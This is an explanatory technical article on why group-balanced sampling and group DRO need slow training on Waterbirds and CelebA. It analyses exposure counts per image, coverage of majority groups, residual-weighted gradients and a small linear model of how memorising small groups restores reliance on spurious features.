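# Why group-balanced sampling memorises small groups quickly and learns slowly from majority data

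## What is group-balanced sampling, and what is said to go wrong with it?

Group-balanced sampling is a way to choose training examples for a machine-learning model when the data fall into groups of very different sizes. The sampler fills each batch (the few dozen examples used for each update to the model) with equal numbers from every group on average, repeating examples from small groups as often as needed. Researchers use it to keep classifiers from relying on patterns that hold for most of the training data but fail for the rest.

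Methods of this kind tend to need very slow training. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023) proposed a reason in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*. When training is fast, they argued, the model memorises the small groups while most of the data from the large groups is still new to it, and the large groups then dominate the rest of training.

### Groups and worst-group accuracy

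The usual test case is Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2020). They cut birds out of photographs in an existing collection and pasted each onto a background of water (ocean or a natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The model has to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training set, 95 per cent of the waterbirds are on water and 95 per cent of the landbirds are on land.

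The bird is the core feature here because it determines the label. The background is a spurious feature because it goes with the label in most of the training data but does not determine it. A group is the set of all examples that share a class label and an attribute, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. Predicting the label from the background gives the right answer in the two majority groups and the wrong answer in the two small ones.

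CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, has the same structure. The label is hair colour, blond or not, and the attribute is gender. About 24 per cent of the women in the training set are blond, compared with 2 per cent of the men, so a model can do well on average by treating a man's face as evidence against blond hair. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) lists the counts for both datasets.

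| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| | Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| | Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| | Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| | All | 4,795 | |
| CelebA | Women, not blond | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| | Men, not blond | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| | Blond women | 22,880 | 14.1% |
| | Blond men | 1,387 | 0.9% |
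| | All | 162,770 | |

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2022) swaps land and water throughout its table of the Waterbirds figures, so the 56 images appear there as landbirds on water. CelebA fits the scheme less neatly than Waterbirds. It has only one really small group, the blond men, and the two groups without blond hair are nearly equal in size.

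Average accuracy hides a reliance on the background. A classifier that ignored the bird and used only the background would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images, or 95 per cent, and wrong on the other 240. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, which is test accuracy on the group the model handles worst. For this classifier, it is zero. Real networks do better, but not by enough. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network in the ordinary way until it fitted the training set, it reached 97.3 per cent accuracy on average and 60.0 per cent on the worst group. To measure accuracy on the rare groups, they had to build a test set that, unlike the training set, split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds.

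Both datasets are still in regular use. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, count them among four standard benchmarks. They note that some Waterbirds labels are wrong, but leave them uncorrected so that their results can be compared with earlier work. The smallest Waterbirds group has only 56 images, so even a few wrong labels in it could matter.

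### How ordinary training works

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss over all $n$ training examples as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its label, and $\ell$ is the loss, a number that is large when the model gives the right label a low probability. The gradient $\nabla L$ is the direction in which a small change to the parameters $\theta$ raises the loss fastest. Each training step estimates the gradient from one batch and moves the parameters in the opposite direction, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step.

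An epoch consists of as many draws as there are training examples, which is 4,795 for Waterbirds. ERM draws every image once per epoch, while group-balanced sampling draws some images many times and others not at all. Deng and colleagues count epochs this way when they compare methods.

Weight decay and early stopping also limit how closely a model fits its training data. Weight decay, also called an L2 penalty, adds a term $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss, which keeps the parameters small. Early stopping selects the model from the epoch with the best score on a separate validation set, rather than from the last epoch. A slow schedule uses a very small learning rate, usually with strong weight decay. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and a penalty coefficient of 0.0001 in their standard runs, and 0.00001 and 1.0 in their strongly regularised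 runs.

These restraints are meant to prevent memorisation. A model memorises a training example when it fits the example through details peculiar to it, such as the exact pattern of leaves behind one gull, that don't help with new images of the same group. Large networks can do this easily. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues explain in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020) that when examples have very many random details, those of any two examples hardly overlap, so a model can use one training example's details to change its output on that example while leaving its output on all the others almost unchanged.

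Memorisation does harm because once a model has memorised its training examples, training no longer pushes it to learn anything better. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, showed this on artificial data with one core feature and one spurious feature. The spurious feature agreed with the label in 90 per cent of training examples, and they made it five times stronger so that the model would learn it sooner. In one version, the examples had no individual details. The model first relied on the spurious feature, but it could fit the exceptions, where that feature disagreed with the label, only by using the core feature, and it became accurate on new exceptions too. In the other version, each example also carried its own random details. The model used these details to fit the exceptions, so its training loss went to zero while it kept relying on the spurious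 feature. These runs used ERM, without any balancing, but the mechanism does not depend on that. A small group pushes the model towards the core feature only until the model fits that group's examples some other way.

### Three ways to balance the groups

Under ERM, the 56 waterbirds on land make up about 1 per cent of the draws, so a batch of 64 images contains less than one of them on average. There are three common remedies for this imbalance.

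Group-balanced sampling first picks one of the four groups with equal probability, then picks an image from that group. All the images stay in the training set, and each of the 56 images in the smallest group is drawn about 21 times per epoch.

Subsampling shrinks the dataset before training starts by discarding random images from the larger groups until every group is the same size as the smallest. This leaves 224 images in Waterbirds, 56 from each group, and 5,548 in CelebA. In Waterbirds, subsampling keeps all 56 images of waterbirds on land, and the model trains on them no more often than on any other image, but 3,442 of the 3,498 images of landbirds on land are discarded.

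Upweighting trains the model on ordinary random batches but multiplies the loss on each image by one over its group's share of the data. That factor is about 86 for a waterbird on land and about 1.4 for a landbird on land. Each of the 56 images of waterbirds on land appears once per epoch and has a very large effect when it does.

| Method | Images available for training | Waterbirds on land in a batch of 64, on average | Factor on their loss |
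|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 4,795 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Group-balanced sampling | 4,795 | 16 | 1 |
| Subsampling | 224 | 16 | 1 |
| Upweighting | 4,795 | 0.7 | 86 |

Group-balanced sampling and upweighting aim at the same target. Write $n_g$ for the number of examples in group $g$ and $m$ for the number of groups. The average gradient under group-balanced sampling is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{g=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\nabla \ell_i$$

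and upweighting gives the same expression without the constant $1/m$, which a change of learning rate absorbs. LaBonte and colleagues make the same point about balancing classes instead of groups: the two methods are equal in expectation. They differ in how the effect of a small group arrives, spread over many draws or concentrated in a few.

LaBonte and colleagues warn that the names for these methods vary from paper to paper. They call balanced draws "upsampling" and discarding data "subsetting". Idrissi and colleagues call balanced draws "reweighting", and Sagawa, Koh and colleagues ran a balanced sampler as a baseline under the name "upweighting". A result reported for "reweighting" may therefore concern repeated images or rescaled losses, and readers can tell which only from the description of the experiment.

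### Group DRO

The best-known algorithm that builds on balanced draws is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Where ERM minimises the average loss over all examples, group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group. With $L_g(\theta)$ for the average training loss in group $g$, the aim is

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_q \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g L_g(\theta)$$

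where the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and add up to one. The two sides are equal because the choice of $q$ that makes the sum largest puts all the weight on the worst group. The right-hand form is the practical one, since an algorithm can shift the weights a little at a time. An earlier version of group DRO jumped to the worst group at every step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings.

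Their algorithm starts from initial parameters $\theta$, initial group weights $q$ and two step sizes, $\eta_q$ for the weights and $\eta_\theta$ for the model. It then repeats five lines:

1. Draw a group $g$ uniformly at random from the $m$ groups.
2. Draw an example $(x, y)$ from that group.
3. Multiply the group's weight by the exponential of its loss: $q_g \leftarrow q_g \exp(\eta_q\, \ell(\theta; x, y))$.
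4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
5. Update the model, with the step scaled by the group's weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell(\theta; x, y)$.

Suppose that the four weights are all 0.25, that $\eta_q$ is 0.1 (the value Idrissi and colleagues used), and that the algorithm draws a waterbird on land with a loss of 2. Line 3 raises that group's weight to 0.305. After line 4, it is 0.289 and each of the others is 0.237. If the loss were 0.01 instead, the weights would hardly change. Over many rounds, groups whose loss stays high gain weight, and their examples cause longer steps. In practice, the algorithm processes examples in batches and adds momentum, which carries part of the earlier gradients into each new step.

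Line 1 is group-balanced sampling. If every weight is fixed at a quarter, lines 3 and 4 can be removed, and the algorithm becomes ordinary training on group-balanced draws with a quarter of the learning rate. The weights can change the size of the steps caused by the 56 images of waterbirds on land, but not how often those images are drawn. They make up a quarter of all draws throughout training. Any problem caused by repeating small groups could therefore affect group DRO too.

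### The claim

Deng and colleagues make their argument in a short passage on training efficiency. Their paper is mainly about their own training method, which starts from a small balanced subset and adds data gradually. They observe that methods with group-balanced batches, including group DRO, need a very small learning rate and large weight decay in practice, and they explain this in four steps.

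1. When each batch contains equal numbers from every group, an example from a small group appears more often than an example from a majority group.
2. If training goes fast, the loss on the small groups therefore falls to a low level early.
3. At that point most of the majority data has not yet appeared in any batch. It goes on to supply most of the gradient in later batches.
4. Training must therefore be slow, so that the model meets varied majority data before it has completely learned the small groups.

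In a balanced batch, all groups appear equally often, but each example from a smaller group is drawn more often than each example from a larger one. Deng and colleagues begin their argument by saying that smaller groups appear more frequently than larger ones, which works only if one counts per example.

The third step depends on the usual cross-entropy loss, in which the gradient from an example scales with its residual, or one minus the probability the model gives to the right label. If the model gives the right label 99 per cent, the residual is 0.01. If it gives 60 per cent, the residual is 0.4 and the gradient is roughly forty times as large, other things being equal. So once the model is confident on the small groups but still unsure about much of the majority data, the small groups have less influence on training, even though each group has the same number of examples in the batch.

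Deng and colleagues do not say in this passage how the model fits the small groups, and they do not use the word "memorisation", but their third step follows from the second only if the model memorises those groups. If it memorises the 56 images of waterbirds on land, it gains no general way to tell the birds apart. The majority images then remain partly unlearned, and the background is an easy way to predict their labels. If the model instead fitted the 56 images by learning to recognise waterbirds, it could also classify most of the majority images, including those it had not yet seen, and they would contribute little further gradient.

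The paper calls this argument "an intuitive explanation" and does not prove it. It does prove a theorem that a two-layer network trained by ERM on unbalanced data learns a strong spurious feature and almost nothing of a weaker core feature. A lemma adds that, on a balanced subset, the pulls towards the spurious feature cancel out from the start of training. Neither result models a sampler that draws the same few examples repeatedly and draws most of the others much less often. For that case the paper offers the four steps and one experimental comparison, in which group DRO did much worse at a higher learning rate.

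## How often does the model see each example?

Deng and colleagues argue that the sampler draws images from small groups often, and that for a while it has not drawn most majority images at all. The sampler and the group sizes determine how often each image is drawn, so arithmetic is enough to check both claims.

### Exposures per example

An exposure is one appearance of a given training example in a batch. With $m$ groups and $B$ examples in a batch, a group-balanced sampler takes $B/m$ examples from each group on average. After $t$ steps it has drawn $tB/m$ times from group $g$. It spreads those draws evenly over the group's $n_g$ examples, so the expected number of exposures per example is

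$$\lambda_g = \frac{tB}{m\,n_g}$$

Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds with batches of 128, which gives 32 draws per group at each step. A given image of a waterbird on land therefore comes up about once every two steps, while a given image of a landbird on land comes up about once every 109.

The ratio of exposures per example between any two groups depends only on their sizes, because $t$, $B$ and $m$ cancel. The model sees each of the 56 waterbirds on land 62.5 times as often as each of the 3,498 landbirds on land, however long training runs. Neither a smaller learning rate nor the weights in group DRO change this ratio. In CelebA, the model sees each blond man 51.6 times as often as each woman without blond hair.

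Some researchers treat ratios of this size as too high. In *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict a patient's sex, age group or race from images of tissue. In their grouped training, they dropped any class that would have needed more than fifty-fold repetition. That rule would remove the smallest group from both Waterbirds and CelebA. Others accept much higher ratios. In *StruMPL*, Asiyabi, Molina-Valero and colleagues (2026) estimated forest biomass from satellite measurements and a far smaller set of field plots, drawing half of each batch from each source. For every pass through the satellite data, the model made about 110 passes through the field plots for Spain and 250 for Africa, and training converged on different timescales for the two sources.

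### How much of a group has appeared

An average of one exposure per image does not mean that the model has seen every image. The sampler draws with replacement, so an image it has just used is as likely to come up next as any other in its group. One draw from a group of $n_g$ images misses a given image with probability $1 - 1/n_g$, and $k$ draws all miss it with probability $(1 - 1/n_g)^k$. The expected share of the group that has appeared at least once is therefore

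$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{n_g}\right)^{k} \approx 1 - e^{-k/n_g}$$

Each image in the group is drawn $\lambda_g = k/n_g$ times on average, so the share of images seen at least once is close to $1 - e^{-\lambda_g}$. The model has seen 63 per cent of the group after an average of one exposure per image, and 90 per cent after an average of 2.3.

*Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* (2019) uses the same expression, multiplied by the group size, to estimate how much of a class's possible variety a set of collected examples covers. In the proof, each draw either repeats something already seen or adds something new, and the chance of something new shrinks by the factor $1 - 1/n_g$ every time. In the largest Waterbirds group, 71 per cent of draws still bring a new image at the end of the first epoch, and the share falls to 10 per cent once the model has seen 90 per cent of the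 group.

Ordinary shuffled training has no such gaps. In PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, the default is to shuffle the whole dataset and go through it once (*Source code for torch.utils.data.sampler*). The library's weighted sampler, which is often used for balancing, instead makes a set number of draws, with replacement by default.

Sampling with replacement is hard to avoid when balancing groups. In the data-loading code of MillionTrees, another software package, a programmer comments that without it "we'll run out of minority samples". If the sampler made 4,795 draws without replacement from the 4,795 Waterbirds images, it would return each image once, and the weights would only move the small groups towards the front of the epoch.

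Sampling details differ slightly between packages. WILDS's *Get started* guide, which documents the package Deng and colleagues built on, describes a loader that first picks groups and then takes a fixed number of examples from each. In the MillionTrees version, an image cannot appear twice in one batch unless its group is too small to fill its share of the batch. On Waterbirds, that rule would let the loader reach 90 per cent coverage of the largest group about one step earlier, out of 250.

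A sampler could also shuffle each group separately and reshuffle a group only after using all its images. It would use all 3,498 landbirds on land in about 110 steps, or 2.9 epochs. By then it would have used each waterbird on land 62 or 63 times, so this method reduces the repetition needed for full coverage but cannot eliminate it.

### The counts for Waterbirds and CelebA

An epoch of 4,795 draws takes about 37 steps at batch size 128 and gives each group about 1,199 draws.

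| Group | Images | Exposures per image in one epoch | Share seen at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.34 | 29% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1.13 | 68% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 6.5 | 99.9% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 21.4 | 100% |

The figure of 21.4 is an average. Counts for individual images vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4.6, so one waterbird on land may be drawn 15 times and another 28. The model has seen 90 per cent of the 56 images in this smallest group after four steps, but it takes 252 steps to see the same share of the largest group.

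| Share of landbirds on land seen | Steps | Epochs | Exposures per waterbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 37 | 1.0 | 21 |
| 50% | 76 | 2.0 | 43 |
| 90% | 252 | 6.7 | 144 |
| 99% | 503 | 13.4 | 288 |

These numbers limit when Deng and colleagues' third step can hold. In that step, most of the majority data is still unseen when the loss on the small groups has become low, but the model has seen half of the two majority groups' 4,555 images after about 1.5 epochs. Read literally, the argument requires the model to fit the waterbirds on land within about 32 exposures to each image. This may well happen at a high learning rate, but it leaves little training time.

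Deng and colleagues selected their fast group DRO models by validation score, which peaked at epoch 15 on average. By then, 99.4 per cent of the landbirds on land would probably have appeared at least once, and each would have had about five exposures. The spread was also 15 epochs, so some runs may have peaked much earlier. In a typical run, though, the later gradient must have come mostly from majority images that the model had seen a few times but not fully learned. The argument still holds in this weaker form, because five exposures is very few compared with the 320 for each waterbird on land.

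The counts per image are similar in CelebA. In one epoch, the model sees each image of a blond man about 29 times on average and each image of a woman without blond hair 0.57 times. It sees 43 per cent of the images of women without blond hair at least once. Seeing 90 per cent of them takes about four epochs, by which time the model has seen each image of a blond man 119 times on average.

However, the datasets differ greatly in the number of updates. At batch size 128, the model needs about 1,550 steps to see half of the women without blond hair in CelebA, but 76 to see half of the landbirds on land in Waterbirds. CelebA is far more vulnerable if fitting a small group depends mainly on the number of updates, but the two datasets are about equally vulnerable if it depends on exposures per image.

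Epochs vary in length, so comparisons between papers need care. In *Explainable Deep Convolutional Multi-Type Anomaly Detection* (2025), a balanced epoch lasts until the sampler has drawn a required number of images from every class, and in one setting it equals 8.41 ordinary epochs. A respondent in the forum thread *WeightedRandomSampler in PyTorch* points out that drawing more examples per epoch amounts to training for more epochs. The respondent also acknowledges that a balanced epoch misses part of the majority class but says that this "doesn't really matter", whereas Deng and colleagues' explanation implies that it can.

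### Does stopping early amount to subsampling?

Idrissi and colleagues noticed the same gap in coverage but drew a different conclusion from it. Their best models trained with balanced draws often stopped after a few epochs. By then, they argued, a model has probably seen all the small-group examples but only some of the majority examples, which amounts to subsampling the majority group. They give the coverage formula above and say that the best model on CelebA stops after 3 epochs, having seen only 44 per cent of majority examples.

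That figure is wrong for three epochs. With the usual 162,770 draws per epoch, their formula gives 44 per cent after one epoch and 83 per cent after three. The stopping time is also doubtful. In their list of best settings, the CelebA model stops at epoch 6.2 on average, by which point it would have seen 97 per cent of the majority. The 3.0 in that list is for Waterbirds and a dataset of online comments. On Waterbirds, three epochs cover 72 per cent of the two majority groups together and 64 per cent of the landbirds on land.

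Group-balanced sampling most resembles subsampling in very short runs. In their early-stopping experiment, Sagawa and colleagues trained group DRO on Waterbirds for one epoch and reached 86.0 per cent worst-group accuracy, although the model would have seen only about 1,015 of the 3,498 landbirds on land. Even this run differs from subsampling, which makes the groups equal in size and uses each remaining image equally often. In one balanced epoch, the model sees about eighteen times as many different landbirds on land as waterbirds on land, and it sees each of those waterbirds about 21 times. Early stopping therefore limits how much majority data the model sees but does not remove the unequal repetition.

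Idrissi and colleagues also use the resemblance to explain a poor result on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Balanced draws reached 69.6 per cent worst-group accuracy, against 78.0 per cent for group DRO, and they suggest that early stopping had in effect discarded much of the data. There is little support for this in the example counts. The best model stopped after two epochs, which is enough to see 64 per cent of the largest group, or some 43,000 examples. Subsampling did about as well with 1,521 examples per group. If missing majority data were the main cause, the model that had seen 28 times as much of the largest group should have done clearly better.

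### What the counts leave out

An exposure can change the model a lot or hardly at all, so two runs that show each image the same number of times could end with very different models. On Waterbirds, Idrissi and colleagues' best balanced run used batches of two images, so its three epochs took about 7,200 updates. Batches of 128 would have given every image the same number of exposures in about 112 updates.

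The learning rate matters even more. Deng and colleagues' slow group DRO runs scored best at epoch 92, after the model had seen each waterbird on land about 1,970 times, compared with about 320 times in the fast runs. The slow schedule therefore repeats the small groups more, but its learning rate was a thousandth of the fast one. If the gradients were equal, 1,970 exposures would move the model about as far as two exposures in the fast runs. If slow training helps for the reason Deng and colleagues give, it does so by weakening each exposure until the model has had time to learn from the majority data.

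Repeated exposures need not be identical either. Sagawa and colleagues trained without data augmentation (random changes to an image each time it comes up), so every repeat of an image was identical. Varying the images should make them harder to memorise, but when Deng and colleagues added augmentation to group DRO, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7 to 85.7 per cent. They suspect the added noise makes it harder for training to converge at a very small learning rate.

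An image of a landbird on land adds little to the gradient, even the first time the model sees it, if the model can already classify it with confidence, whether from the bird or only from the forest behind it. The effect of the 62.5-fold difference in exposures depends on how quickly the residuals fall in each group.

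## Why does the balance between groups break once the small groups are fitted?

The groups in a balanced batch influence the gradient equally only while their residuals are equal. The model memorises the small groups first, which lowers their residuals, and the gradient then begins to push the model towards the spurious feature again.

### How the residual scales an example's influence

Write the two labels as $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and let $f(x)$ be the model's output for image $x$. The margin $z = y f(x)$ is positive when the model is right and grows with its confidence. The model gives the right label a probability of $1/(1+e^{-z})$, so the residual is $r = 1/(1+e^{z})$. The cross-entropy loss is $\ell = \log(1+e^{-z})$, and its gradient is

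$$\nabla \ell = -\,r\,\nabla z$$

The factor $\nabla z$ describes how the margin changes with the parameters, and it differs from image to image. The residual multiplies this factor. Bayat and colleagues show in an appendix that, for a linear model, the product is the prediction error times the input.

In Waterbirds, relying more on the background raises the margin of majority examples and lowers the margin of small-group examples. Majority examples therefore push the model to rely more on the background, and small-group examples push it to rely less, each with a strength that depends on its residual. When each kind fills half the batch, the net push towards the background is proportional to the average residual of the majority examples minus that of the small-group examples.

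An untrained model gives both labels roughly even odds, so all residuals are close to 0.5 and the net pull is zero. If the average residual later falls to 0.01 in the small groups and 0.4 in the majority groups, the pull rises to 0.195. The small groups then still make up half the batch but account for only 2 per cent of the summed residuals. On the same scale, ordinary training on Waterbirds starts with a pull of 0.45, because the background predicts the label in 95 per cent of the images. Balancing removes that pull at the start of training, but in this example more than two-fifths of it returns once the small groups are fitted.

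### What Deng and colleagues proved

Deng and colleagues analysed a simplified image made of three patches in random order. One patch holds the core feature, with strength $\beta_c$ and the sign of the label. Another holds the spurious feature, with strength $\beta_s$ and the sign of the attribute. The third is random noise. The attribute agrees with the label in a share $\hat\alpha$ of the training examples, which form the large group. The network has two layers. Each of its filters $w_j$ takes the inner product with every patch and cubes it, and the output is the sum:

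$$f(x) = \sum_j \sum_p \langle w_j, x^{(p)}\rangle^3$$

Their theorem tracks how closely each filter aligns with each feature during ordinary training. Because of the cube, the gradient is proportional to the square of the current alignment, so an alignment $u$ grows by the rule

$$u_{t+1} = u_t + \eta A u_t^2$$

This growth is explosive. If two features start at the same size and one has twice the growth constant $A$ of the other, the faster one reaches full size by the time the slower one has doubled. Small differences in $A$ therefore determine which feature the network learns.

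Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the spurious feature has a growth constant of at least $\beta_s^3(2\hat\alpha - 1)$ and the core feature has one of at most $\beta_c^3$. The network thus learns the spurious feature first when

$$\beta_c^3 < \beta_s^3\,(2\hat\alpha - 1)$$

Waterbirds has 95 per cent agreement, which makes the right-hand side $0.9\,\beta_s^3$, so the spurious feature needs to be only about 4 per cent stronger than the core feature. Deng and colleagues ran a simulation with 10,000 training examples, 98 per cent agreement and a spurious feature five times as strong as the core feature. Ordinary training reached 97.7 per cent accuracy overall but zero on the worst group. When they swapped the two strengths and kept the imbalance, the network learned the core feature.

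The factor $2\hat\alpha - 1$, which is the large group's share of the data minus the small group's, also appears in other analyses. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a similar condition, without the cubes, for very wide networks. They prove that early in ordinary training, the expected margin is positive for majority examples and negative for small-group examples. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, find that the first updates to a linear model change its weight on the spurious feature in proportion to the same factor. In all three analyses, the factor is zero when the groups are equal in size.

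Deng and colleagues state the balanced case as a separate lemma. For one filter $w$, the update to its alignment with the spurious feature is proportional to

$$\beta_s^3\left(\sum_{i \in \text{large}} r_i - \sum_{i \in \text{small}} r_i\right)\langle w, v_s\rangle^2$$

where $v_s$ is the direction of the spurious feature. The proof treats all residuals in the first iterations as constants of the same order, which leaves the difference between the group sizes. If the groups are equal, the difference is zero. Residuals of the same order need not be exactly equal, so the cancellation is approximate, and the explanation that accompanies the lemma in fact speaks of "nearly the same amount" of gradient from each group.

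Deng and colleagues wrote the lemma for the warm-up stage of their method, which trains on a balanced subsample, so it doesn't cover repeated draws or memorisation. The lemma holds only while the residuals remain comparable. The wider analysis also assumes that the network's response to the noise patch stays tiny for the large group, but it makes no such assumption for the small group, where memorisation would happen.

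If the network memorises the small group using its noise, the second sum in the formula goes to zero and nothing offsets the first. With half the draws from each group, the growth constants become roughly $\beta_s^3/2$ for the spurious feature and $\beta_c^3/2$ for the core feature, as long as the large group's residuals are still high. The stronger feature then grows faster, as it does without balancing.

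*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that an easier spurious feature delays learning of the core feature in a two-layer network. Its discussion predicts that balancing would slow the initial learning of the spurious feature. The paper has a similar gap because its proof uses online training, where every batch consists of new examples, so the network cannot memorise any of them.

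### Two groups in a linear model

A small linear model can illustrate how balance and memorisation interact. The illustration is not a published result, but it follows Sagawa and colleagues in giving each example a core feature, a spurious feature and noise that the model can use to memorise the example.

Each input contains a core feature with value $cy$, a spurious feature with value $sa$ and a noise vector with squared length $S$. The attribute $a$ equals $y$ in the majority group and $-y$ in the small group. The noise vectors of any two examples are at right angles, so what the model learns from one example's noise doesn't affect its output for another. The model has a weight $w_c$ for the core feature, a weight $w_s$ for the spurious feature and one weight for each noise dimension, all starting at zero.

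The margins of the training examples are

$$z_{\text{maj}} = c\,w_c + s\,w_s + q_{\text{maj}}, \qquad z_{\text{small}} = c\,w_c - s\,w_s + q_{\text{small}}$$

Here $c\,w_c$ is the core margin, $s\,w_s$ is the spurious margin, and $q$ is the memorised margin, the part of the margin that comes from an example's own noise. Examples in the same group differ only in sign and noise, so they have the same margin and the same residual. The memorised margin is zero for a new example.

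The balanced loss gives each group a weight of one half. If time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, gradient descent changes the weights and memorised margins at these rates:

$$\frac{dw_s}{dt} = \frac{s}{2}\,(r_{\text{maj}} - r_{\text{small}}), \qquad \frac{dw_c}{dt} = \frac{c}{2}\,(r_{\text{maj}} + r_{\text{small}}), \qquad \frac{dq_g}{dt} = \frac{S\,r_g}{2\,n_g}$$

Both groups push the core weight up, but they push the spurious weight in opposite directions. The memorised margin grows faster in a smaller group because each of its examples carries a larger share of the group's weight.

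At the start, every residual is one half, so the core weight grows and the spurious weight does not move. The memorised margins also grow. With 56 examples in the small group and 3,498 in the majority group, the small group's memorised margin grows 62.5 times as fast, matching the ratio of exposures per example. The small group's total margin is therefore larger after the first step, so its residual drops below the majority group's and the spurious weight begins to rise. The balance starts to fail well before the small group is fully fitted, and it fails gradually.

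The rise in the spurious weight partly corrects itself. It raises the majority margin and lowers the small-group margin, which brings the residuals closer together again. But a higher residual also makes the model memorise the small group faster, and that reopens the gap. If the spurious weight adjusts quickly, which requires $s^2$ to be much larger than $S/(2n_{\text{small}})$, the two residuals stay nearly equal throughout. The two margins must then be nearly equal as well, which gives

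$$s\,w_s \approx \frac{q_{\text{small}} - q_{\text{maj}}}{2}$$

The spurious margin, $s\,w_s$, settles near half the gap between the memorised margins. A new small-group example has a margin of $c\,w_c - s\,w_s$, so the model misclassifies it once half that gap exceeds the core margin, $c\,w_c$.

While the residuals are equal, the core margin and both memorised margins grow in proportion to the same quantity, the residual added up over training. Dividing one by the other gives

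$$\frac{s\,w_s}{c\,w_c} \approx \frac{S}{4c^2}\left(\frac{1}{n_{\text{small}}} - \frac{1}{n_{\text{maj}}}\right)$$

For groups of 56 and 3,498, this ratio passes 1 when $S$ is about $228\,c^2$. A noise vector with 228 details, each as strong as the core feature, has this squared length. An image has many more details than that, though most are weak.

The table shows the result for several amounts of noise, with $c = 1$. In every row, the model has been trained until it assigns 90 per cent probability to the right label of every training example in both groups.

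| Noise $S$ | Core margin | Spurious margin | Memorised margin, small group | Memorised margin, majority | Probability of the right label, new small-group example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| 100 | 1.51 | 0.66 | 1.35 | 0.02 | 70% |
| 228 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 2.20 | 0.04 | 50% |
| 400 | 0.78 | 1.37 | 2.79 | 0.04 | 36% |

Accuracy on new majority examples is about 90 per cent in all four rows. The training losses don't distinguish the rows either, since both groups always have the same loss. Group DRO, which reacts to differences in training loss, would therefore have almost nothing to correct, even in the last row.

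If the two groups are the same size, the bracket in the last formula is zero and the spurious weight stays at zero, however much the model memorises. The harm comes from memorising one group faster than the other. This fits a result from Sagawa and colleagues, who found that larger models trained on subsampled data did better on the worst group, even when they were large enough to fit every training example.

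The spurious feature must also be stronger than the core feature. The spurious margin grows at $\frac{s^2}{2}(r_{\text{maj}} - r_{\text{small}})$ and the core margin at $\frac{c^2}{2}(r_{\text{maj}} + r_{\text{small}})$. If $s$ is no larger than $c$, the first rate cannot exceed the second, and new small-group examples are still classified correctly. Deng and colleagues' theorem has the same requirement.

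In the linear model, the majority's dominance of the later gradient is a poor predictor of failure on new small-group examples, although Deng and colleagues blame that dominance. With $S = 400$, $c = 1$ and a strong spurious feature ($s = 5$), the majority residual late in training is only 14 per cent higher than the small-group residual, so the majority supplies 53 per cent of the summed residuals. The spurious margin is still 1.6 times the core margin, and the model fails on new small-group examples. With the same $S$ and $c$ but a weak spurious feature ($s = 1$), the majority supplies 81 per cent, but the spurious margin is only 0.6 times the core margin, and the model classifies those examples correctly. The gap in residuals stays narrow in the first case because the model is using the spurious feature, and a small change in a strong feature's weight can close most of the gap.

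### What the linear model leaves out

All majority examples in the linear model have the same core and spurious features, so a model that has learned from some of them has nothing more to learn from the rest. Majority data that the sampler has not yet drawn therefore does not affect the result. Real landbirds differ in species, pose and size, so images the model has not yet seen could keep the majority residual high for longer. The problem can arise without Deng and colleagues' third step, though that step may make it worse.

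The features are also fixed, whereas a neural network changes its features during training. The networks in the Waterbirds experiments were pretrained on other images, so they can already tell many birds apart. This amounts to a larger $c$, which makes failure less likely. The noise in real images is also not fully private to each image. If a network fits one image of a gull in a forest by the pattern of the leaves, its output for other forest images may change too.

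The equations follow the average gradient and ignore the randomness of individual batches, so drawing an example more often has the same effect in them as giving its loss a larger weight. They also leave out weight decay. The learning rate only sets how fast the model moves along its path, so the linear model can explain why balance fails but not why slower training should help.

### Related analyses of majority dominance and memorisation

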